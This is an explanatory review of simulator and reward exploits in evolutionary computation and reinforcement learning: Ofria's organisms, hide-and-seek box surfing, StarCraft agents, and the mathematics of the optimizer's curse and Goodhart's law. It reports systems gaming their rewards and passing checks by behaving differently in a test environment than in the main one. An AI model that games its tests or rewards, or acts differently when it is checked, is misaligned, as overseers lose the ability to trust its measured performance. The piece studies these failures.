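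Charles Ofria, a researcher at Michigan State University, had to fix an experiment twice while studying how digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves, evolve to withstand harmful mutations. The study required him to stop the organisms from evolving faster replication. Whenever a mutation occurred, he paused the system, measured the mutant's replication rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it replicated faster than its parent. The test environment stood in for the main one, much as a simulator stands in for the physical world.

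Replication rates stayed constant at first and then started to rise. Lehman and colleagues explain that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs. These organisms passed the test and then replicated faster in the main environment. Ofria responded by drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, which helped but did not solve the problem. Organisms now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, and one that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test.

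His second repair, which worked, was to track replication rates along each line of descent in the main environment and remove any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Because he measured replication there directly, differences between the test environment and the main one no longer helped organisms survive. Engineers who use a simulator can rarely do the same, since they would have to measure every candidate on the real system.

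Lehman and colleagues report that this experience led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs, explore unusual behaviour and refine knowledge of a system's requirements. A program that overflows the simulator is a failure as a brake design, but it is useful for testing because it exposes a flaw in the simulator. Later researchers recognised this work as an early contribution to search-based software engineering, which applies search algorithms to software development problems.

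The flaw also mattered for Feldt's original purpose because the same environment evaluates every program that the search produces. Feldt wrote in 1998 that this environment must be free of errors because it is "a single point of failure". *Forcing Software Diversity by Making Diverse Design Decisions* (Feldt, 1998) analysed 435 evolved versions of a braking controller. If all 435 had evolved against one faulty force calculation, many could have shared the same fault, and a vote between them would have offered little protection.

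The Freiburg researchers had less reason to change the game, because *Q\*bert* was a standard benchmark and a team that corrected it could no longer compare its scores directly with everyone else's. Lehman and colleagues do not mention a fix.

### What the anecdotes can establish

One reliable report is enough to show that search can exploit a flaw in a simulator. The cases above also show that such exploits are not limited to one engine or one careless programmer. They involve six different programs: Sims's engine, a soft-robot simulator, a model of an aircraft brake, a game engine, an energy model and an Atari game. The flaws were in different parts of these programs, including the integrator, the collision code, the rule for choosing the time step and the storage of large numbers.

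The reports also give some evidence about causes, because fixing a suspected flaw roughly tests whether it caused the behavior. The *NERO* robots stopped climbing the walls after the developers fixed the bug in Torque, which supports their diagnosis. Cheney's team made three changes, and it is unclear from the account which of them was necessary. The explanation for Sims's swimmers has independent support, since it follows from the algebra of Euler's method that fast motion will gain energy. The cause of the second *Q\*bert* bug is unexplained.

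Lehman and colleagues do not report how many runs produced an exploit in any of the simulator cases. Cheney's team carried out 35 runs for each experimental condition in the published study, and the anecdote could read the same whether the vibrating robots appeared in one run or all 35. But Lehman and colleagues do use the word "consistently" in the story about *NERO*, which suggests that wall-walking was not a fluke in that game.

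The way Lehman and colleagues gathered the stories favours striking events, because a story could be chosen only if someone remembered it and thought it worth sending in. Three decades of digital evolution could produce 32 good stories even if exploits were rare.

Another weakness of these reports is that they rely on memory. Lehman and colleagues place Feldt's brake on an aircraft carrier, whereas Feldt wrote in 1998 that the system stops aircraft on a runway. The difference does not affect the overflow, but it shows that details can shift even when the original researcher is a co-author. The story about the carbon atoms gives no date, publication or name for the second law, so outsiders can check little of it. The soft robots are better documented, because Lehman and colleagues print images of the vibrating motion.

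Other biases make exploits look rarer than they are. Researchers usually throw such results away because they do not contribute to what the researchers are looking for, according to the web page for *Digital Evolution with Joel Lehman, Dusan Misevic, and Jeff Clune*, a Software Engineering Daily podcast interview with the paper's lead authors. Lehman and colleagues add that papers conventionally report the final successful experiments as if there had been no others. They also expect that many stories have already been lost as researchers retired.

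The collection also omits exploits that nobody noticed. The ones it includes were noticed because creatures flew into the air, a search solved a hard problem almost immediately, or a score was 40 times the previous record. A walking robot that gained 5% of its speed from an integration error would probably pass for a slightly better walker. Lehman and colleagues sensibly advise researchers to watch their simulated solutions regularly, but this would not reveal an error of that size.

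It is hard to say which of these biases is larger. The survey that Lehman and colleagues propose would not settle the question, because it would measure how often researchers are surprised and would miss exploits that nobody noticed. To estimate how often exploits occur, researchers would need to collect a complete set of runs, including the unremarkable ones, and check each result in a more accurate simulator or on a physical system. Zhou and colleagues' audit of robot benchmarks came close to this, but it examined policies that had learned from demonstrations.

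## Hide-and-seek and other reinforcement learning runs

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment is much better documented than most of the stories from digital evolution, which depend on what researchers remember. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the game in detail, plots three separate training runs and provides code. The researchers wanted to know whether competition alone could lead agents to use tools, and they came across several exploits.

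### The game

The hide-and-seek game runs in MuJoCo. Each episode has one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes, two ramps and a random arrangement of walls and rooms. Each agent is a sphere that can turn and moves by applying a horizontal force to itself. It can grab the nearest object in front of it, which binds the two together, or lock an object in place. Only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

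An episode lasts 240 moves. The first 96 are a preparation phase, when the seekers cannot move and nobody receives a reward. At each later move, every hider receives +1 if all the hiders are out of sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside an 18-metre square receives −10. The reward has no term for boxes or ramps.

The agents learned through self-play, which means that they trained against opponents who were improving at the same time. Whenever one team found a better strategy, the other team's old strategy stopped working so well. Baker and colleagues count six stages:

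| Stage | New behaviour | Episodes played |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers climb into shelters with ramps | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride boxes to the shelter | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock the boxes too | 458 million |

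These figures are approximate. The last comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, and the others come from the paper. Elsewhere in the paper, Baker and colleagues say their standard model needed 132 million episodes, or 34 hours of training, to reach the fourth stage.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. The agents played another 270 million episodes before the seekers found a way in. Benson reports in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and the whole experiment took five days.

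### How box surfing works

The boxes are too tall to climb without a ramp, as Quanta Magazine explains. A locked ramp can't move, but a seeker can still climb it. The seeker drags an unlocked box to the ramp, climbs the ramp and moves onto the box. It then grabs the box and pushes itself towards the shelter, and the box slides along with it. When the seeker reaches the shelter, it jumps inside. A seeker on top of a box can also see over walls.

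A real player could not travel like this. A person walking on top of a box pushes it backwards as hard as it pushes them forwards, so the two forces cancel and walking cannot drive the person and box forwards together. At best, the player could jolt the box along a little by shifting their weight suddenly.

In the game, the force acts on the agent and nothing receives the opposite push. Suppose that the agent has mass m and the box has mass M, and that the agent's grip holds them together. If the agent applies a force F and the floor resists with friction f, their shared acceleration a is given by:

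(m + M)a = F − f

The box therefore slides whenever F is larger than f. If the player were walking, the box would also receive a push of −F, which would cancel F and leave the box where it was.

The agents could apply this force from the first episode, but surfing became useful only much later. While the ramps were free, a seeker could push one up to the shelter. Surfing also takes several steps, and the seeker gains little until it has completed all of them.

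The agents' progress also depended on their surroundings. In all three settings with random walls, they went through all six stages. Without walls, teams of one to three agents reached only the fourth stage, and single agents reached only the second, in which the hider ran away and used boxes as movable shields. The movement rule was the same in every setting, so the flaw alone was not enough to produce the exploit. A simulator can also run for hundreds of millions of episodes before a flaw visibly affects the agents' behavior.

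Baker and colleagues randomised the number of agents, the boxes, the walls and the starting positions, and found that more variety led to more stages of strategy. This randomisation could not have prevented surfing, because in every layout an agent could push itself along without touching the ground. To make surfing unreliable, the researchers would have had to vary the movement rule.

The amount of experience in each training update also affected how far the agents progressed. The standard batch contained 64,000 short sequences of play. According to OpenAI's blog post about the project, agents trained with batches of 8,000 or 16,000 never reached the fourth stage in the allotted episodes, so they never started surfing.

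### A bug or a design choice

Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator. Baker and colleagues more precisely attribute it to how the agents move. MuJoCo worked correctly, because when a program applies an outside force to a body, the engine should move that body and anything attached to it. The researchers had chosen to drive the agents with such a force instead of giving them legs or wheels. This makes little difference on the ground, where the floor would supply the necessary push anyway, but it matters once an agent can stand on a movable object and hold on to it, because the force then moves both.

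A newer version of MuJoCo would therefore not stop the surfing. The researchers would have to switch off the force when an agent leaves the ground, or apply an equal and opposite force to the object underneath.

By the test in the first section, surfing is still a simulator exploit if the agents represent players who walk. The simulator includes the movement rule as well as the engine, and surfing would fail under a correct rule. Surfing would not be an exploit if the agents represented flying machines, because a powerful drone could sit on a box and drag it along by pushing against the air. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) describes a later version of the game in which agents have drone-like flight and are meant to move without touching the ground.

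The OpenAI team left surfing in. Bowen Baker, the lead researcher, told Benson that it was probably the behaviour that surprised them most, and he told Quanta Magazine that its appearance was exciting. This makes sense because the purpose of the project was to see what agents would invent. The paper presents surfing as the fifth stage of its main result, but its closing discussion also lists surfing among the "small inaccuracies" that agents were skilled at exploiting.

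These two descriptions are hard to reconcile with one of the paper's conclusions, that competition between agents can lead to "physically grounded" behaviour. The first four stages support that conclusion reasonably well, since people could build such shelters and climb such ramps. But the fifth stage depends on a force that no walking player could produce, and the sixth is a defence against the fifth.

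### How the hiders responded

The hiders learned to lock all the boxes during the preparation phase, before they built their shelter. This made the seekers' exploit harder to use without any change to the program, whereas in the digital evolution cases researchers had to repair the program to stop an exploit.

The defence was incomplete, and the hiders' average reward continued to fall even after they discovered it. Baker and colleagues think this is because teams of one or two often ran out of time. An episode can contain nine boxes and two ramps, which leaves a single hider fewer than nine moves for each object, including the time to reach it. Compared with a single hider, teams of two locked 25% more boxes and teams of three locked 36% more.

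Competition also does not protect against exploits that the other team cannot counter. The hiders could counter box surfing because the game already let them lock boxes.

### The other exploits

In early versions of the hide-and-seek game, the floor was endless. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders learned to grab a wall and run backwards indefinitely, keeping it between themselves and the seekers, and that they would always win this way. Packt Hub, summarising OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, says that hiders ran off with a box "in rare cases" when there was no penalty for leaving the play area. These accounts are compatible, since a strategy that always wins may still be hard to discover.

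The researchers stopped this behaviour with outer walls and a penalty of −10 for leaving, which is five times the difference in reward between being hidden and being seen for one move. The physics was correct, since a real wall would also block the seekers' view, but the program lacked a boundary that a real playground would have.

The other two exploits involved ramps. Hiders got rid of ramps by pushing them through the outer walls at the right angle, which is a contact error. Quanta Magazine writes that the simulator prevented impossible events such as agents walking through walls, but the ramps evidently still got out. Seekers found that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to an OpenAI post quoted in The Sociable. OpenAI does not explain the launch in the post. The engine may have been pushing overlapping bodies apart, as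 it does in other contact errors.

Baker and colleagues do not describe a fix for either ramp exploit, and they leave the design of environments without such behaviour to future research. A simpler version of the game did penalise agents for taking objects outside, which would have discouraged the hiders from removing ramps, but Baker and colleagues do not say that this was the reason for the rule.

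In another of the team's games, seekers collected food and hiders tried to protect it. The researchers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the seekers, who could not yet move, into a corner and shut them in with boxes. This did not exploit a flaw in the simulator, since it would also work against real opponents who were not allowed to move. The researchers called the behaviour "completely surprising" but admired how effective it was.

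The researchers then tried several versions of a penalty for hiders who went near the outer walls. Without any penalty, the trapping strategy appeared after 35 billion samples of experience. It took about 70 billion when the penalty applied only after the preparation phase, and about 140 billion when it applied throughout the episode. In the last case, the hiders stayed near the middle and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

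### StarCraft and the sliding humanoid

The StarCraft agents that left the field of control exploited a gap between the training software and the game, because leaving handed the battle to the game's built-in AI. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that these agents trained without reward shaping (extra rewards for intermediate progress). The rising rewards therefore probably reflected battles that the army really won. They were misleading because they measured the skill of the built-in AI instead of the learning agents' skill, which the researchers wanted to measure.

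Mikayel Samvelyan, who also worked on the benchmark, described a different case, in which the reward did include intermediate progress. Agents earned reward by damaging an enemy's health or shields, and some enemy units can regenerate their shields. The agents learned to let these units recover and then damage them again, even when they could have killed them. This is an objective exploit, because the shields worked as StarCraft's designers intended and the flaw was in the reward.

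Dharna and colleagues write that the agents left the field of control after the researchers had patched the shield exploit. Foerster says this happened in "the first experiments" without shaping. The accounts agree if those experiments came after the patch, but his wording leaves the order unclear.

The humanoid slid along on its hips after researchers removed the height limit that ends a trial when the torso drops too low. The limit saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without it, a robot that walked well for ten seconds and then thrashed on the floor would get less credit for the good steps, because the algorithm scores each action by the rewards that follow it.

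Batra and colleagues used an algorithm called PPGA, which looks for many different gaits and sorts them by how much of the time each foot touches the ground. They removed the height limit to see what else PPGA would find. The humanoid slid with its torso and hands in the air, and its feet hardly touched the ground. The researchers had previously thought that foot contact times near zero were impossible.

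The usual limit would have ended the trial before the humanoid could slide. Removing it did not change the physics, so the slide may be a legitimate surprise, like the six-legged robot's elbow gait, but it could also depend on an error in how the engine models friction at the hips. Dharna and colleagues do not mention a test in another engine or on a physical robot.

### How researchers collected the newer stories

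*AI Finds A Way*, which appeared in August 2026, differs from a set of published experiments because it includes accounts that researchers gave directly to Dharna and colleagues. The StarCraft and humanoid stories both came from such accounts, although the benchmark and the PPGA algorithm each have a paper.

The collection contains 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. For 16 of them, the scientists involved gave new first-hand accounts. The other ten come from public descriptions such as papers, interviews and blog posts, and in some of these cases Dharna and colleagues contacted the researchers for more detail. They mark the researchers' own words as quotations and list the source of each story. A public repository accepts further submissions.

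Dharna and colleagues wanted behaviour that had surprised researchers working on something else, so they mostly leave out tests designed to see whether an AI system would deceive or manipulate people. The stories range from Go and poker to NetHack, Minecraft and quantum optics, and many do not involve faulty simulators.

This collection is easier to check than the earlier one from digital evolution, because readers can see which words are the researchers' own and where each story came from. Like the earlier one, it is weak evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, because the editors selected striking cases. The two collections are not fully independent, since Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune worked on both. The 26 stories show that the behaviour occurs with many kinds of algorithm and task, but they do not establish that it is "commonplace", as Dharna and colleagues conclude.

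### Hide-and-seek with a pretrained agent

In October 2026, *AgentGarten*, a technical report by Chi, Miao and colleagues from the research group MirroS, described a new version of hide-and-seek. It used GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model that had already learned about objects and tools from its training data. One hider arranges the scene and then hands over to one seeker. The agents see first-person images, which a neural network generates from the shapes in the simulator, and they act by writing short Python programs.

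Each side improved by reviewing its own attempts after every round of five games and adding written lessons to a "playbook" for the next round. Hiders were building shelters by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games).

Chi and colleagues compare these figures with the 25 million and 100 million episodes in the original experiment. They point out that this is not a direct comparison of learning efficiency, because OpenAI's agents started with random networks and had to discover everything for themselves. They omit this warning from the abstract, where they claim "a substantial gain in learning efficiency".

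Chi and colleagues describe a hider that blocked an entrance with a panel and seekers that used a ramp to climb over walls. One seeker fell short on its first jump, moved the ramp closer and tried again. All of these actions would make sense in a real room, and Chi and colleagues do not report any exploit of the physics.

The absence of surfing does not show that pretrained agents avoid exploits. In the original game, surfing appeared only after hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, and the new agents had just begun to use ramps. They had also played only dozens of games, compared with 380 million in the original. Chi and colleagues do not say whether an agent in their world can push itself along while standing on an object, so surfing may not have been possible.

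A pretrained agent might be less likely to stumble on a strange exploit early on than an agent that begins with random movements, because pretraining biases it toward ordinary uses of ramps and panels. Measuring how much difference this makes would take a much longer run in a world with a known flaw.

### What a published run adds

Other researchers can use the released code to inspect, run and modify OpenAI's environment, but a modified version does not necessarily test the original result. For example, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* changed how the agents move and trained the seekers with a different algorithm, so its results cannot confirm or contradict OpenAI's episode counts.

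Repeated runs help to show whether an exploit was a fluke. Baker and colleagues trained the standard version three times with different random seeds. Even if an exploit appears in all three runs, its true probability of appearing in any one run could be as low as about 37%, since 0.37³ is roughly 5%. Surfing also appeared in the settings with fewer agents or less varied boxes, which is further evidence that it wasn't a fluke. None of the simulator exploits from digital evolution has evidence of this kind.

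Training curves are a poor way to detect an exploit, although they show when behaviour changed. When the seekers learned to surf, the curves showed only a slight increase in how far boxes moved during the main phase. Baker and colleagues note that a team's reward does not necessarily change when it discovers a new skill. In the StarCraft case, the reward curve looked like ordinary progress, and the researchers discovered the exploit when they watched the agents play.

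Baker and colleagues compared different team sizes, walls, boxes and network designs, but they also did not report a run in which agents could push themselves only while touching the ground. Such a run would test their explanation of surfing, which should disappear if the explanation is right. There is much less evidence about the two ramp exploits. The paper covers them only with a general remark about inaccuracies in the physics and does not report how often the exploits occurred.

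## Why choosing the best score favours the simulator's errors

Probability theory gives a general reason to expect simulator exploits. A search that keeps the highest scores favours anything that raises a score, including the simulator's errors.

The simulated score S of a design is the sum of two parts:

S = V + X

V is the score the design would get in a correct simulation, and X is the simulator's error for that design. A high simulated score S can come from a high V, a high X or both, so the designs with the best scores tend to have above-average errors. A physics engine may make the same error every time it simulates a design, in which case repeating the trial does not remove it. The theory is simplest if the search draws designs at random and keeps the one with the highest score, although real searches do not work like that.

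### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that when analysts estimate the value of several options and a manager picks the one with the highest estimate, the manager should expect that option to be worth less than its estimate. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average zero.

In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero. Each estimate has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so the manager who chooses that option expects 0.85 but gets zero.

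The gap between the best design's score and its true value grows with the number of candidates. If all designs have the same true value and standard normal errors, the expected gap is about 1.5 for 10 designs, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. For a million designs it is only 4.9, because large normal errors are very rare.

The expected disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value. When the true values of the three options are one unit apart, it falls to 0.54, and the manager picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three units apart, the figures are 0.07 and 98%. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these disappointment figures as a correction, because an error in their original simulation had made most of them too low, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54.

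The manager can be disappointed without having chosen badly. If all the options have the same true value, picking the one with the most favourable error loses nothing. Because of the optimizer's curse, the simulated score of an optimised design will usually be too high, but this does not mean that a harder search produces worse designs.

### The same bias in robot training

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) describe a closely related effect in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers rarely know a robot's exact masses and friction, so they may train a policy on several simulated versions of it with different values and keep the policy with the best average score. Muratore and colleagues define the simulation optimisation bias as the expected value of this best score minus the best average score any policy could achieve over all possible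 versions.

The bias can't be negative, because the winning policy always scores at least as well on the sampled versions as the truly best policy does. The truly best policy's sampled score is right on average, so the winner's must be right or too high on average. The bias is zero only in special cases, such as when one policy is best in every version.

Muratore and colleagues describe a person in a catapult who is on either Mars or Venus and wants to be thrown as low as possible. The person can only choose how far to extend the spring, and the safe setting differs between the planets. Suppose the planets are equally likely and each planet's safe setting throws the person 8 metres up on the other planet. The height grows with the square of the distance from the safe setting, so a setting halfway between the two safe ones gives 2 metres on both planets, which is the best possible average.

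A planner who has sampled only Mars will choose the Mars setting and predict a height of zero. That setting's true average across the two planets is 4 metres, because the height on Venus is 8 metres. With n random samples of the two planets, the lowest height that the planner can calculate averages 2 − 2/n metres. The lowest true average is 2 metres, so the calculated height is on average 2 metres too low with one sample and 0.2 metres too low with ten.

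This is an argument for domain randomisation, which trains a policy across many altered versions of a simulator. However, the result assumes that the real system comes from the same distribution as the simulated versions. Sampling more versions does not help with an error that they all share, such as the movement rule in hide-and-seek.

### When harder selection still helps

Now suppose that the designs differ in quality, and that V and X are independent and both standard normal. On average, a design's true value is then half its score. The best of 10 designs scores about 2.2 and has a true value of 1.1. The best of 1,000 scores 4.6 and has a true value of 2.3, and the best of 100,000 scores 6.2 and has a true value of 3.1. Searching more designs therefore widens the gap between the best score and the true value, but it also finds a better design.

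This is a mild form of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call the mild form benign. In this form, the correlation between score and true value fades towards zero among the highest-scoring designs, but their average true value keeps rising.

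They also consider errors that are related to the true value. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of X and c their covariance, which is negative if large errors tend to go with poor designs. When all the quantities are normal, the average true value of designs that score above a high threshold m is approximately:

(a + c)m / (a + b + 2c)

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors do, which ensures that true value rises with score on average. Without that assumption, average true value can fall as score rises, even if the errors are normally distributed. If true value has variance a = 1, error has variance b = 4, and their covariance is c = −1.5, true value falls by an average of a quarter of a point for each extra point of score. This could happen when an exploit interferes with real ability. For example, a creature that uses its muscles to twitch cannot also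 use them to paddle.

### One bug in ten thousand

Errors do more damage when most are zero and a few are very large. Suppose that the simulator is exactly right for nearly every design and that true values are standard normal, but that one design in 10,000 triggers a bug worth 10 extra points. A random search then gives these results:

| Designs tried | Chance of including the bug | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value | True value if there were no bug |
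|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 3.9 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 7.9 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 11.5 | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 12.5 | 2.5 | 4.9 |

If the sample contains a design with the bug, that design almost always wins, because it typically scores about 10, while the best design without it among 100,000 scores only about 4.4. The winning score rises with each increase in sample size in the table, but the winner's true value peaks at around 1,000 designs and falls to half that peak by 100,000.

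This simulator is excellent by ordinary standards. Its average error is 0.001 points, and the correlation between simulated score and true value is 0.995. A researcher who tested it with a search of 1,000 designs would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong.

The true value recovers in the last row because a million designs include about 100 with the bug. All of them get the same 10 points, so the search picks the one with the highest true value. It does about as well as a search that tried only 100 designs in a simulator without the bug. The recovery depends on the bonus being the same for every design with the bug. If some gained more than others, the search would favour those with the larger bonus.

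### Heavy and light tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. A standard normal variable exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ draws. If the chance of exceeding x is instead 1/x³, which is a power law, a value above 10 occurs about once in 1,000 draws. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for power laws. When true values are normal and errors follow this power law, a score far above 10 almost certainly results from an error.

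In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about selecting designs that score above a threshold. Both assume that the true value V and the error X are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected designs falls back to the average of all designs, so extreme selection is no better than picking at random. If the error's tail instead falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected designs grows without limit as the threshold rises.

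Selecting more strictly by score can also make the results worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the true values, score and true value can become negatively correlated among the top designs. Their results suggest a rough rule that, with such errors, selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between score and true value. At a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%. Lowering the limit to the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

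A search that keeps one design in a million goes far beyond these limits. But the rule can be much too strict. For the rare bug, where the correlation was 0.995, it gives a limit of 10%, yet harder selection kept improving the winner until the search had tried about 1,000 designs. With normal errors and the same correlation, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's formula suggests that the score would remain informative down to about one design in 5 × 10²¹.

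The bug is formally light-tailed because its error never exceeds 10, and the true value grows without limit as the search gets larger. But that is little help to somebody who can run only 100,000 trials. Kwa and colleagues recognise this problem in a footnote, where they call a bounded error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over its range. The error from one bug hardly fits that description, but the error in a simulator with many bugs might, if the rarer bugs gave larger bonuses.

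Errors with a heavier tail can do less harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which all the errors are heavy-tailed and the largest ones go to the poorest designs. The average true value of the selected designs falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. The harm therefore depends on which designs receive the errors as well as on the shape of the error distribution.

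It is unclear which kind of tail real simulators have. Kwa and colleagues tested two neural networks that score text written by language models, and the scores were mostly consistent with light tails. But their largest random sample contained 30,000 texts, and a sample of that size would have only a 3% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit. So they also used an optimisation method to look for text with extreme scores, and it found only modest improvements.

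A physics engine could plausibly produce heavy tails. Explicit Euler multiplies a body's energy at every step, so it grows exponentially with time. If growth rates were normally distributed across designs, the final energies would follow a log-normal distribution, which is heavy-tailed. This is only a rough argument, because drag and short trials would cut off the most extreme values.

### Discounting a high score

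Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior, which describes what values are plausible before the analysis. If V and X are both standard normal, the corrected estimate is half the score. This correction makes the forecast right on average, but it shrinks every score by the same proportion, so the ranking doesn't change.

Allowing for noise can change the ranking when some scores are more reliable than others. A commenter on the blog post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of coins. One box has an accurate label of 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels could be wrong by up to 19 either way, and the highest is 60. Someone who allowed for the noise would have chosen the box with the accurate label instead of the one labelled 60.

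The accuracy of the correction depends on the assumed distribution of errors. In the rare-bug example, an analyst who correctly measured the error variance as 0.01 but assumed the errors were normally distributed would lower a score of 11.5 only to 11.4, when the design's true value would be about 1.5. An analyst who knew about the bug would realise that a design almost never scores 11.5 without it, and would subtract the full 10 points.

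### The simulation lemma

A single error value per design doesn't show how the error builds up during a trial. The simulation lemma gives an upper bound on this buildup. According to *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022), Kearns and Singh first proved the lemma in 2002.

Suppose that a policy earns a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and that a reward t steps in the future counts for γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. The total reward can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which also serves as the effective horizon. For γ = 0.99, both are 100. Suppose also that the simulator calculates rewards correctly but gets the probabilities of what happens next slightly wrong. In any state, the differences between the simulated and real probabilities add up to at most ε. The lemma then states that:

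|simulated total − real total| ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²)

The error can grow with the square of the number of steps a policy runs, so doubling the steps can roughly quadruple the error. Luo and colleagues say this is why some researchers use learned simulators only for short stretches, such as fewer than ten steps.

For long horizons the formula is much too pessimistic, and it can even exceed the highest possible total. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, replace it with the tightest possible limit, which for correct rewards is:

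1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For example, suppose a robot earns one point for each step it stays upright. The real robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step and earns nothing after a fall, but the simulator leaves out falls. ε is 0.02, because the simulated probability of staying upright is 0.01 too high and that of falling is 0.01 too low. With γ = 0.99, the simulated total is 100 and the real one is about 50. The gap between them equals Lobel and Parr's limit of about 50, while the original lemma allows a gap of 99.

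The limit holds for every policy, so a stronger search can't find one that exceeds it. Lobel and Parr also show that, in reality, the policy that scores best in the simulator falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the limit. The factor of two arises because the simulator may score the winning policy too high and the truly best one too low.

### Accuracy on recorded data

The lemma requires the simulator to be accurate in every state, and Luo and colleagues note that this is hard to achieve or check. Developers of learned simulators usually measure the average error on recorded data instead. A low average gives much weaker protection, because search can lead a policy to states that are rare or absent in the data.

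The relevant errors are those the simulator makes in states the policy visits. *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024) includes a version of the lemma, for trials of fixed length, that adds up the errors over those states. If a simulator predicts 9,999 of 10,000 recorded states perfectly and gets one completely wrong, its average error over the recorded states is 0.01%. For a policy that spends half its time in the bad state, the average error is 50%, which is 5,000 times as high.

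*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) makes the same point about a model that is 99% accurate on average but fails on one transition that a policy can learn to visit repeatedly. The paper's guarantee multiplies the average error by a "coverage constant", which grows when the data cover the policy's states poorly. If the data omit a state, the average error contains no information about it, and the guarantee gives no useful limit.

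Luo and colleagues present a version of the lemma that uses the average error but adds a penalty for how far the new policy differs from the one that collected the data. The penalty grows very quickly. With γ = 0.99 and two possible actions, a policy that chooses one of them 50.25% of the time instead of 50% incurs a penalty as large as the highest possible total reward. The guarantee is therefore not useful for a policy that search has substantially changed, though such a small change doesn't necessarily cause a large error.

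Hand-written simulators have a similar weakness when developers test them mainly on realistic cases, as William Punch's carbon model showed.

Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against a policy chosen to maximize the gap between simulated and real total reward. They prove that finding this policy is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is the simulator's error at each step. The simulator then needs to be accurate only in states that a policy can reach and in ways that affect the reward. For instance, it doesn't need to reproduce the static on a television in the background of a robot's task.

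### How real searches differ from random draws

Evolutionary algorithms and reinforcement learning build on earlier successes, so they can find an exploit much sooner than its rarity among random designs would suggest. Suppose an exploit needs five particular actions, each chosen from ten options. A random sequence has a one in 100,000 chance of getting all five right. If each correct action raises the score on its own, a search that settles one action at a time needs at most 50 trials. If the score rises only when all five are correct, such a search is no better than guessing.

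Sims's swimmers were probably the easier kind, since slightly faster twitching would have given slightly more energy. Box surfing was closer to the harder kind, because a seeker gained little until it completed every step.

The simulator also tends to make similar errors on related designs. Most of the 30,000 creatures in one of Sims's runs were modified copies of earlier ones, so they were not independent draws. A search like this is less likely than independent sampling to come across a bug that is far from anything it has tried. But once one creature exploits a bug, its descendants can fill the population. The search then tries thousands of variations on the exploit and keeps the ones that gain most from it.

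Search cannot exploit some bugs at all. The faulty constant in PhysX discarded only small triangles, so it would not affect a scene built from large blocks. A robot whose simulated motors have realistic speed limits cannot twitch fast enough to exploit some integration errors. A simulator with many known bugs can therefore still produce designs that work.

Many errors lower a design's score, so search mostly avoids the designs they affect. This does surprisingly little harm. If errors ruined the scores of a random half of 100,000 designs, the expected true value of the winner would drop only from about 4.4 to 4.2. The loss is greater when the same error affects every good design of a certain kind. For example, a physics engine that made all flexible legs unstable would steer the search towards stiff ones, and the researcher might conclude that stiff legs were better.

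## Measured exploitation of learned simulators

A learned simulator usually imitates a robot, a game or another program that researchers can still run, so they can test the same policy in both and measure how much higher it scores in the simulator. Researchers call trials inside the learned simulator "imagined", and they call it "model exploitation" when a policy scores well there only because of prediction errors.

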